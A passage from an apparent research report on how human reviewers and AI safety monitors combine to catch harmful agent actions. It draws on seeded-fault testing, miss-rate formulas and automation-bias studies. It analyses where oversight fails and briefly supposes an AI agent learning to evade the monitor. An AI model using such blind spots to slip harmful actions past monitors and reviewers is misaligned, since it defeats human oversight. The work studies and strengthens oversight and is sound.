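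A test with a high share of harmful items will therefore tend to overstate the reviewer's catch rate in daily work. The same reviewer might catch 86% of harmful items with 14% false alarms in a test where half the items are harmful, but 70% with 5% false alarms in their normal queue. Adding harmful test cases to the normal queue avoids most of this problem. Adding 30 to the 1,089 flags, for example, raises the harmful share only from 8% to 11%. But in unfiltered traffic, where only 0.1% of actions are harmful, adding them at the airport's rate of 2.9% would make harm about thirty times as common.

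Seeding can also improve the performance it is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues asked students to search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers added 50 displays containing a T throughout the task and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the other Ts, with no increase in false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the students improved mainly at finding the kind in the added displays. Reviewers who often see seeded backdoors may similarly get better at finding backdoors but not data theft.

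Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempted remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also raised false alarms. A catch rate measured on a seeded queue may also fall if the company stops seeding, and nobody will be measuring it then.

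Results may also depend on when in a shift the seeded cases appear. EU rules limit continuous X-ray inspection to 20 minutes, but in Buser's laboratory experiment screeners kept up their performance for an hour, with or without breaks. In her four-month field study at an airport, catch rates fell with time only when screeners had many images to inspect per minute. Seeded cases should be spread over busy and quiet periods and not confined to the first few minutes, because such a test would miss any decline over a long approval session.

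Finally, reviewers may behave differently if they suspect a test. The airport's screeners knew the system was monitoring them. This is hard to avoid in a permanent programme and does little harm if screeners can't tell which bags are tests. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as inserted images may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that no fictional threat is present. Frequent covert tests with real objects help prevent this.

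### Seeded faults for people who review AI

No AI company has publicly reported a comparable test of the people who review its monitors' flags, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a policy report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Apollo has tested the monitors by planting failures in real agent transcripts from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

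Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout a company's agent activity and reporting the share that neither the monitors nor the people catch. They point to airport screening and to US clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. They also suggest giving senior staff flawed AI proposals on decisions reserved for people, such as whether to deploy a model, and counting how many the staff reject. They accept that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people who suspect a test behave differently.

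The share of flaws that get past everyone measures the whole pipeline. To measure the reviewers separately, the company would also have to record which flaws reached a person and what that person decided. Very few flaws might reach a person, since Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them. A test of the reviewers would therefore need to put seeded cases directly into the final queue.

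Even there, collecting enough seeded cases would be slow. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a queue of 50 transcripts a week would include one or two. Collecting 30 would take about five months, and collecting 100 would take well over a year, even if one person read every transcript. A higher rate would be faster, but it would make harm seem more common and the tests easier to notice. The company would also have to make sure that no backdoor or other planted flaw stayed in its software after a reviewer approved it, whereas an airport's fictional gun disappears from the screen after the screener responds.

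Separate test sessions can supply more cases. Ghanem proposes that the company periodically measure reviewers' unaided catch rate, by having them look for seeded faults without seeing the machine's output, and track the results over time. This would show whether reviewers can still do the task themselves, since people who rely on a machine may lose practice. Ghanem also suggests that in normal work reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which would provide a regular sample of independent decisions. The paper reports no trial of either measure.

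The unaided rate may be well below the rate in the queue, where flags show the reviewer where to look. It could be higher if a long run of false alarms has made the reviewer too quick to dismiss flags. If the monitor broke down or an agent learned to evade it, the unaided rate would better indicate what the reviewer could still catch.

An unaided test can't easily reproduce how rare harm is in real traffic. At a base rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 actions to see 30 harmful ones. A session with 30 harmful and 30 harmless actions is practical, but the reviewer will probably object more readily than usual. The harmless actions help to reveal this. If the reviewer stops 14% of them in the test but only 5% of comparable ones in daily work, at least part of a higher catch rate in the test comes from the reviewer objecting more often.

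## How the two error rates combine

Testing the monitor and the reviewer separately gives a company a miss rate for each. In a parallel check, where the reviewer judges without seeing the monitor's flags, a harmful action gets through only when both miss it. The combined miss rate is the product of the two rates if the reviewer is just as likely to miss the actions the monitor missed as the ones it caught. Under that condition, a monitor that misses 10% of harmful actions and a reviewer who misses 30% would together miss 3%.

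Usually the reviewer is more likely to miss them, because some harmful actions are hard for anyone to spot. Suppose that 80 of 100 harmful actions are easy and 20 are hard.

| | Easy (80 actions) | Hard (20 actions) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Reviewer misses | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| Both miss | 0.5% | 28% | 6% |

Multiplying the two miss rates works within each column, easy or hard, because there a miss by one party doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. Across all 100 actions, multiplying the overall miss rates gives half the true figure. The gap of three percentage points is the covariance of the two miss rates, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The covariance is positive when the same actions tend to be hard for both parties.

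This kind of overlap hurts a parallel check but helps a gate, which stops harm only if both the monitor and the reviewer catch it. If their errors were independent, this monitor and reviewer would stop 63 of the 100 actions in a gate. With the overlap they stop 66, because the reviewer would have let through many of the actions the monitor misses even if they had been flagged. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.7 in the running example was valid only because the 70% was measured on flagged actions.

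### How much errors overlap

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped that independently written versions of a program would rarely fail together. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, and Littlewood, Popov and colleagues apply it to combinations of fault-finding techniques. How well a combination works depends on both how good each technique is and how much the techniques overlap.

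People and AI models also tend to make errors on the same items, though apparently less than AI models do with each other. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four AI models to tell real photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence from AI-generated ones. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with the 9.9% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation in correct answers was 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model. Some of that difference may be noise, since each image had only two or three human judgements on average.

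Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar pattern on 3,957 questions, including some that required spotting deceptive behaviour or unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people working without AI help were wrong on 37.5% of the questions, and the AI model Sonnet was wrong on 34.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13% of the questions, but both were wrong on 22%. On the held-out test data, errors correlated at 0.41 between people and a model, and at 0.60 between two models.

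To measure the overlap, a company needs verdicts from both the monitor and the reviewer on the same large set of cases. Amoei and colleagues propose such an audit for hospitals. In their hypothetical example with 1,000 cases, the clinician errs on 9.5%, the model on 7.5% and both on 1.5%, which is about twice the 0.71% expected if the errors were independent. They suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the independent level. But a pair whose errors were independent would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

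### The conditional formula

Besides overlap, another difficulty is that the reviewer's miss rate may change once they can see the monitor's output. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) addressed this problem in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, for radiologists using software that marks suspicious features on mammograms. They first considered a model in which the software and the radiologist look for features separately, and the radiologist then classifies the features either one found. They rejected it because nobody can observe when a radiologist stops detecting and starts classifying, and because the software's marks might affect both.

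Their replacement makes no assumption about how the machine affects the person. The machine either catches a harmful item or misses it, so

P(human misses) = P(human misses | machine catches) × P(machine catches) + P(human misses | machine misses) × P(machine misses),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The human makes the final decision, so the human's misses are also the pipeline's misses. The formula holds for every harmful item in any pipeline with a human decision at the end, and the same equation with harmless items gives the false alarm rate.

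It becomes easier to use with three letters. Let *m* be the machine's miss rate, *h* the human's miss rate on items the machine catches, and *t* the difference between the human's two conditional miss rates. The human's miss rate on items the machine misses is then *h* + *t*, and

P(human misses) = *h*(1 − *m*) + (*h* + *t*)*m* = *h* + *mt*.

The term *h* is the harm that gets through even when the machine succeeds, and *mt* is the extra harm when it fails. If *t* is 0, the human does equally well whether or not the machine catches an item. If *t* is 1, the human is right exactly when the machine is.

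In the running example, the reviewer misses 30% of the harmful actions that the monitor flags, so *h* is 0.3. The monitor misses 10%. Because the pipeline is a gate, the reviewer never sees an unflagged action and therefore misses every harmful one, which makes *t* equal to 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. The pipeline's miss rate is

0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.37,

the same 37 of 100 as before. If the monitor were an adviser instead, and the reviewer caught half of the unflagged harm, *t* would fall to 0.2 and the miss rate to 0.32.

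For fixed *h* and *t*, the pipeline's miss rate rises linearly with the monitor's, with slope *t*. The line starts at *h*, so no improvement to the monitor can bring the pipeline's miss rate below *h*. This minimum is 30% here and 10% for the pipeline with the two rates swapped.

### Easy and difficult cases

Averages over all cases can mislead, so Strigini and colleagues apply the formula to each class of cases and weight each result by how common its class is. They illustrate this with invented but realistic numbers for cancers that are easy or difficult to find.

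| | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Machine's miss rate (*m*) | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Human's miss rate when the machine catches (*h*) | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Human's miss rate when the machine misses (*h* + *t*) | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| System's miss rate (*h* + *mt*) | 0.143 | 0.605 |

The system misses 23.5% of cancers in the trial but 18.9% in the field. The rate falls only because the field has fewer difficult cases, not because the machine or the human has improved. A company that tests its pipeline on an unusually hard set of attacks could correct its miss rate in the same way, if it knew how common each kind of attack was in real use.

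Suppose the machine's designers can cut its miss rate tenfold, but only for one class. Improving it on the difficult cases lowers the system's miss rate from 0.189 to 0.171, while improving it on the easy ones lowers it only to 0.187, even though they make up nine-tenths of the cancers in the field. This is because *t* is 0.5 for a difficult case but only 0.04 for an easy one, since radiologists find most of the easy cancers whether or not the machine marks them. Even with a perfect machine, the system would miss 16.6% of cancers in the field, which is the average of *h*.

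The same numbers show why a designer needs more than the average of each term. In the field, the machine misses 10.4% of cancers on average, and *t* averages 0.086. Combining these with the average *h* gives 0.166 + 0.104 × 0.086, or 0.175, which is too low. The machine misses most often on exactly the cases where its misses do the most damage. Allowing for that adds a covariance term:

P(human misses) = average *h* + (average *m* × average *t*) + covariance of *m* and *t*.

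Here the covariance is 0.014, which brings the total to the correct 0.189 and accounts for more than half of the harm that machine misses add. If the machine's misses fell mainly on cases that radiologists find easily without help, the covariance would be negative and the system would do better than expected from the averages. A designer might therefore accept a monitor with a higher overall miss rate if it caught more of the cases that reviewers cannot find by themselves.

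### What a large *t* can mean

Strigini and colleagues warn that a large *t* may not mean that reviewers depend on the machine's flags. A class may mix easier cases, which both machine and human tend to catch, with harder ones, which both tend to miss. The human's miss rate is then higher when the machine misses, even if the human ignores the machine.

The reviewer in the first table, for example, never saw a flag. They miss 6 of the 10 actions that the monitor misses and 24 of the 90 that it catches, so *t* is 0.60 − 0.27, or 0.33. Suppose the company now shows this reviewer the flags and the reviewer ignores them. A perfect monitor would leave the miss rate at 30%, because the hard actions would be no easier for the reviewer. But someone estimating the effect from the company's records would expect the rate to fall to the floor of 27%.

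In data from Shi and colleagues, for example, people who saw no AI output were wrong on about 24% of the questions that Sonnet answered correctly and 63% of those it got wrong. Counting all errors and not just missed harm, *t* was about 0.40 without any influence from the model. When other participants saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, the two figures were about 16% and 79%, and *t* rose to 0.63. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because people did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. The study did not establish random assignment to the conditions, so the rise in *t* may not be entirely due to the assistance. But anyone who had seen only the assisted results could have mistaken the whole 0.63 for reliance on the model.

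The distinction affects what a company should do, because telling reviewers to trust the monitor less may reduce its influence on them but does not make hard cases easier. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) similarly object to the term "over-reliance" because organisations tend to respond to it with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes of the errors it describes.

### Sensitivity and threshold

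The formula takes the conditional miss rates as given, but signal detection theory can help explain them. Sorkin and Woods treat the alarm and its operator as two detectors that receive noisy, partly correlated information about the same events. Each has its own sensitivity, measured by *d′*, and its own threshold.

In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) explain that the combined sensitivity of the human and the alarm depends on both sensitivities, both thresholds and the correlation between their sources of information. They also explain that the human should require less evidence of their own to object after an alarm than after silence, because harm is more likely when the alarm has sounded. The better the alarm, the further apart these two thresholds should be.

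In their example, an alarm and a human each have a *d′* of 1, half of all cases are harmful, and a miss counts twice as much as a false alarm. Working alone, the human does best catching 88% of the harm, with a false alarm rate of 58%. With the alarm, the ideal thresholds also catch 88%, but the false alarm rate falls to 45%. The human then misses 3% of harmful items when the alarm sounds and 43% when it does not, so *t* is about 0.39 for a person who uses the alarm perfectly. A large *t* can therefore come from sensible use of a monitor as well as from hard cases or excessive trust.

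Together, the pair reaches a *d′* of about 1.3, a modest gain. If the human could see the alarm's underlying score instead of a yes or no, the limit would be about 1.4. An alarm with a *d′* of 2 and a human with a *d′* of 1 reach at most 2.06, barely more than the alarm alone. These figures are upper limits because they assume ideal thresholds and that the alarm's and the human's information is uncorrelated among harmful items and among harmless ones.

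Correlated information lowers the limit, because a second opinion based on the same evidence adds little. One laboratory experiment tested this by having people watch a system for abnormal states with the help of an automated alarm, while also doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The person and the alarm received identical, partly different or entirely separate information. The pair's sensitivity fell as the overlap in their information increased. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was large, which is probably the more common situation outside the laboratory. A reviewer who reads the same transcript as the monitor, or only the monitor's summary of it, may also have a large overlap with the monitor.

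A monitor's threshold is easier to change than its sensitivity, and the best threshold for the monitor and reviewer together may be looser or stricter than the best one for the monitor alone. A reviewer can dismiss false alarms, so a gate may work better if the monitor flags more. But every extra false alarm takes up the reviewer's time and makes a flag weaker evidence of harm. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, report that Sorkin and Woods found the pair may outperform the human alone only when the alarm's false alarm rate is fairly low.

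The monitor in the running example has a *d′* of about 3.6. If its scores follow the standard bell curves, moving its threshold without changing its sensitivity has these effects.

| Monitor's catch rate | False alarm rate | Flags per 100,000 actions | Precision | Reviewer catch rate needed to stop 63 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.28% | 363 | 22% | 79% |
| 90% | 1% | 1,089 | 8% | 70% |
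| 95% | 2.5% | 2,575 | 4% | 66% |

With the looser threshold, the monitor catches five more harmful actions, but the reviewer has more than twice as many flags to read. If the reviewer's catch rate on real flags fell from 70% to below 66%, the pipeline would stop less harm than before. With the stricter threshold, the monitor catches ten fewer harmful actions than at the original threshold, but a reviewer with a third as many flags might read them more carefully. If the reviewer's catch rate rose above 79%, the pipeline would stop more harm than before. The best threshold therefore depends on how the reviewer's catch rate changes with the number of flags, which tests of the monitor alone don't measure.

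### When the monitor changes

The straight line from *h* is therefore a guide only for small changes. If the company replaced its 90% monitor with a 95% one and the reviewer still missed 30% of flagged harm, the pipeline's miss rate would fall from 37% to 33.5%. A rise in the reviewer's miss rate from 30% to 34% would cancel the gain. Strigini and colleagues note that readers might become less attentive if the machine seemed more dependable, although it may miss cancers too rarely for readers to notice an improvement.

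The conditional rates can shift even if the reviewer does not change, because a new monitor can send the reviewer harder cases. The five additional actions that the new monitor catches are probably harder to judge than the 90 that the old one caught. If the reviewer upheld only two of those five flags, they would miss 30 of 95 flagged actions instead of 27 of 90, and *h* would rise from 30% to almost 32%.

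A better monitor may also weaken reviewers over time. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice. In the model, a more informative automated checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. But the organisation then stops paying for routine practice, and when the checker first fails, staff detect 21.5% of errors instead of 75%. The model shows how a reasonable attempt to save money could cause such a decline, but it does not estimate how often this happens.

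Changes to the AI under supervision also matter. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. They found that further training of the controller could make the monitor less effective, and could even make the car less safe overall while making the controller's own behaviour safer. An AI agent that learns to avoid blatant mistakes could have a similar effect on an oversight pipeline if most of its remaining harmful actions are ones that neither the monitor nor the reviewer can spot. Amoei and colleagues would require hospitals to repeat their audit after every material change of model version, and expect this to be hardest where vendors release updates often.

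## How the monitor's flags change the reviewer's judgement

If reviewers miss harm more often when the monitor also missed it, the cases may be harder, or the reviewers may be using the monitor sensibly or trusting it too much. Measuring how much the monitor changes their judgement requires comparing decisions on the same items with and without its output. Most such experiments come from medical imaging and airport security, and a few newer ones have people check the work of AI models.

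A monitor can influence a reviewer both when it raises a flag and when it doesn't. Compliance is the tendency to act on a flag, and reliance is the tendency to relax when there is none. Some of each is sensible. Too much compliance leads to errors of commission, in which the reviewer acts on a wrong flag. Too much reliance leads to errors of omission, in which the reviewer overlooks something the monitor did not flag. Automation bias covers both kinds of error. Compliance can also become too low when many false alarms lead people to dismiss true ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

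The pipeline's design limits which of these errors a reviewer can make. When the monitor acts as a gate, the reviewer never sees unflagged items, so the lack of a flag can't lead them to pass one. But if the monitor highlights a single step in a long transcript, they may read the rest less carefully. A reviewer who has the monitor as an adviser can make all of these errors.

In one strict test of automation bias, people judge an item, see the machine's output and can then change their answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, recommends counting the correct first judgements that wrong output overturns, which leaves out errors people would have made anyway. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) used a similar count to compare the US Military Academy with the general public, and found a rate of at most 9% in each group. The method captures only commission errors, and it may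 understate them for reviewers of flagged items, who usually see the flag first. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view.

### Missing what the monitor did not mark

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports unexpected omission errors in a study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In an earlier trial with 50 film readers, the marks had made no significant difference to average performance, but the software had missed only about 16 cancers, too few to show how readers respond to its failures. The 2004 study therefore used 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had marked the cancer correctly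 in 10 of those 30, marked only the wrong area in 11 and marked nothing in 9.

Twenty readers examined the cases with the software's marks and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. To check whether this was just because the cases were hard, the researchers showed the same cases to 19 other readers without the marks.

| Share of cancers recalled | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Software marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
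| Software marked only the wrong area | 53% | 66% |
| Software marked nothing | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |

Readers with the software missed 79% of the cancers it left unmarked, while readers without it missed 54% of the same cancers. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the software's failure to mark these cancers caused 25 of the 79 percentage points, or about a third of the misses, and the difficulty of the cases caused the rest. After experienced readers re-examined the cancers, the researchers concluded that six were probably invisible on the films. Without those six, the miss rates are 67% and 46%, and the absence of marks still accounts for about a third of the misses.

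That share is uncertain, because the researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random. The readers with marks also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped. The difference was not statistically significant, but this group may have been less ready to recall anyone. These readers also had no warning that the software, which they knew as a sensitive tool, would miss so much.

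The readers may have stopped searching too early when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. Reassurance would also explain why they wrongly recalled only 6% of the healthy women whose films had no marks, compared with 12% for the other group. The software put about two marks on an average case, mostly on harmless features, so the absence of marks was often more informative than the marks themselves.

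Few readers seem to have noticed that the software was failing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same share of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. So a company can't count on its reviewers to report that a monitor has got worse.

Modern AI can have a similar effect. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. With the AI, they recalled 75% of the women with cancer, down from 81%, and 14% of the healthy women, down from 33%. They missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 they had missed.

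After seeing the AI's output, individual radiologists changed 168 readings from suspicious to clear and only 6 from clear to suspicious. About two-thirds of the changes to clear were correct. By the usual formula, the radiologists' *d′* rose from about 1.3 to 1.75, so they became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. They also became much less ready to recall women. If the AI's output caused the lost cancers, it also caused the radiologists to stop recalling 71 healthy women. Some of the changes would probably have happened without the AI, since everyone first read without it and radiologists often disagree with their own earlier readings.

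### Helping some readers and hindering others

A monitor can change reviewers' decisions even when its average effect is near zero. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial in which 50 readers each read the same 180 mammograms with and without the software's marks. They defined the difficulty of each of the 60 cancers as the share of readers who missed it without marks, and each reader's ability as their catch rate minus their false alarm rate, also without marks. They then used a regression to estimate how the marks changed the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty.

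With the marks, the 44 less able readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 more correct decisions out of 1,980. The six most able readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer correct decisions out of 90.

The software had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones, where readers most needed help. Without it, the six strongest readers caught 40% of the harder cancers and the others caught 29%. With it, the strongest readers caught only about 26% and lost their advantage. A company that gives its best reviewers the hardest cases could lose much of the benefit of doing so if a monitor's flags affect them in the same way.

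This result is better treated as a hypothesis than as an established effect. The researchers chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing the effects, and the intervals do not account for that choice. The stronger group has only six readers. Because the researchers selected them for high scores without the marks, some of their decline may be regression to the mean. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little influence because ability was not significantly correlated with the catch rate, but the *p*-value was 0.08, so this is weak support for their view.

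### Acting on wrong flags

Commission errors can be common when people believe that a system is good. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. Part of each gap probably comes from correct suggestions improving the ratings, rather than wrong ones making them worse.

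Readings without AI show how many errors reviewers would make anyway. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, the inexperienced readers saw something suspicious in 11 of 30 readings without the AI and in 23 of 30 with it. About half of their false suspicions with the AI were therefore due to its marks. The very experienced readers saw something suspicious in 11 of 30 readings either way. These shares are rough because there were so few readers, but they show why the same wrong flag can account for much of one reviewer's error rate and none of another's.

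### Ignoring true alarms

Frequent false alarms have the opposite effect. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) gave 122 airport screeners a simulated X-ray task with software that raised an alarm for possible explosives. They varied how well the software could tell explosives from other objects (its *d′*) and the share of its alarms that were true. The software helped little when screeners could find the explosives by themselves, but it helped a lot on harder tasks if its *d′* was high.

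Screeners complied with alarms less often when precision was lower. With a false alarm rate of 20% and a precision of 30%, they ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. A log of these decisions would show a catch by the software and a miss by the screener, even though the screener had learned to doubt the software because of its false alarms. Hügli and colleagues recommend giving operators clear instructions on how to respond to alarms whenever precision is below 50%, and in the running example it is 8%.

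Dismissing more flags when most are false can be reasonable. We can use signal detection theory to estimate how much difference this could make if a reviewer keeps the same ability and priorities and adjusts perfectly when the company changes the monitor's threshold. For someone with the ability of the reviewer in the example, upholding 70% of real flags and 5% of false ones is the best choice at that precision if missing a harm is about 3.3 times as bad as wrongly blocking an action.

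| Monitor's catch rate | Precision | Reviewer's catch rate on real flags | Harmful actions stopped, out of 100 | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22% | 85% | 68 | 37 |
| 90% | 8% | 70% | 63 | 50 |
| 95% | 4% | 55% | 52 | 51 |

The pipeline stops the least harm at the loosest threshold, even though the monitor catches the most harm there. After the change from 90% to 95%, the reviewer's catch rate falls from 70% to 55%. The monitor's new threshold causes the whole decline, and the reviewer is just as skilled as before, but someone who compared only the reviewer's two catch rates might conclude that the reviewer had become careless. The table illustrates a mechanism and does not predict a particular pipeline's results, because real reviewers may adjust by more or less than this and the extra flags would probably be harder to judge.

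In a gate, the reviewer sees only flagged items, so the monitor's precision is also the share of harmful items in the reviewer's queue. This makes it hard to tell whether the reviewer misses harm because of the cry-wolf effect or because people generally tend to miss rare targets. The distinction matters little for attribution, because the monitor determines how rare harm is in the queue. A company could estimate how much the monitor's false alarms affect the reviewer's catch rate by placing the same seeded cases in queues with different numbers of false alarms and comparing the results.

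### Flags in the wrong place

A monitor can also flag a harmful item for the wrong reason. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, studied this by testing 112 professional screeners and analysing the results of 99. The software looked only for explosives, but the screeners also had to find guns and knives. In every group, the software caught 75% of the bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms over 534 images. In one group, all the wrong alarms were on harmless bags. In a second, they were all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and a third group had half of each.

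Screeners who got misplaced alarms missed more knives, a difference of about 8 percentage points between groups. The pattern was less clear for guns, which are easier to see. Only half of the knife images in the second group had a misplaced alarm, so the effect on those images may have been larger than the average. But the third group did no better, though only a quarter of its knife images had a misplaced alarm. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the second group learned that a wrong alarm meant a weapon somewhere else, while those in the third group had no such pattern to learn.

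The screeners complied with far more of the correct alarms than the wrong ones, so they were not following the alarms blindly. Their ratings of trust in the software were about the same in all three groups, which means a trust questionnaire would not have shown which group was missing more knives.

Scoring flags by transcript is misleading when a flag points to the wrong action. Suppose a monitor flags an agent's transcript because of a harmless file deletion, and the reviewer checks the deletion, dismisses the flag and overlooks a stolen credential forty steps later. Scoring by transcript would credit the monitor with catching the harm and blame the reviewer for missing it. If flags were scored by the action they pointed to, the theft would count as a miss by the monitor, whose flag also drew the reviewer's attention away from it. Alberdi and colleagues scored marks by location, so they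 counted a mark on the wrong area as a failure of the software. An AI company can do the same only if it records what each flag referred to.

Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm for a second search, whatever the first screener thinks of the alarm. The screener would still check the image for weapons. This prevents a screener from wrongly dismissing an alarm, but it requires extra searches, most of them after false alarms if the alarm's precision is low.

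### People who check AI output

The effort a verdict requires also affects whether people follow a machine. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables in company reports. The researchers told participants that an AI had produced the figures, but they had written the figures themselves and planted errors. Some participants, chosen at random, had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong.

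Participants who had to enter a figure rejected fewer suggestions and let more wrong ones through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as a sign of automation bias. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. The extra work mainly made people less willing to reject suggestions. Since nobody did the task without suggestions, the experiment can't show how much the suggestions themselves misled people.

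The design of the review task can change a reviewer's decisions, regardless of the monitor's accuracy or the reviewer's skill. In an oversight pipeline, upholding a flag often takes more work than dismissing it, because the reviewer may have to write a report or start an investigation, while dismissing the flag takes a click. Reluctance to do the extra work would then make reviewers dismiss true flags.

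Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven. That conflicts with other research, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which early experience with a system strongly shaped later behaviour. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Those who viewed it favourably accepted more of the wrong figures, so a monitor's apparent influence may depend partly on who is reviewing. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference.

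People may also follow a model they know is fallible. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They then questioned an AI model, GPT-3.5, and could revise their answers. The model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%.

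Participants' final answers were right about 82% of the time when the model's answer was right, but only 38% of the time (72 of 192) when it was wrong. If their first answers to those 192 questions were as accurate as their first answers overall, 45% would have been wrong without the model, and seeing its answer raised the error rate by about 17 percentage points. They would still have scored higher overall by always accepting the model's answer, so telling them to trust it less might have helped on the questions it got wrong but lowered their total score.

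Half of the participants first read arguments from the model for both possible answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. In a second study, people researched a GPT-4 answer online and became more confident in it even when it was wrong. Both models are now old. Newer ones are wrong less often, so reviewers have fewer errors to find but more reason to accept the ones that remain.

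### Experts doing familiar work

Some of this evidence may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. Of the studies Ziadeh and Knoche collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Most of those that found it used paid online workers or gave people tasks outside their own jobs. The few that tested experts on their normal work found much weaker evidence, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts on their normal work. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no reason to check the AI's recommendations properly.

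This objection is fair for experiments with online workers, but it does not explain the results in breast screening, where professional readers did a familiar task. Those readers knew that no patient depended on their answers, and the tests included far more cancer than they would normally see. Real work might make them more careful, but it might also make them miss more, because cancer is rarer and they have less time.

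AI companies' reviewers fall between these groups. They have a stake in the result, and many are experts in software. But reviewing AI agents' work is a new job, and a long transcript can be much harder to verify than a mark on an image. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research suggesting that people defer to automation more when its output is complex to check. Expertise can also decline. One study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. If a monitor weakens reviewers' skills in this way, it also contributes to their errors on items they review without it.

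The EU's AI Act addresses over-reliance on a system's output but not under-reliance. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on the output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. A warning against over-reliance might help a reviewer who accepts wrong flags, but a reviewer who already dismisses true flags after hundreds of false ones could take the warning as a reason to dismiss more.

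## When the pair does better than either part

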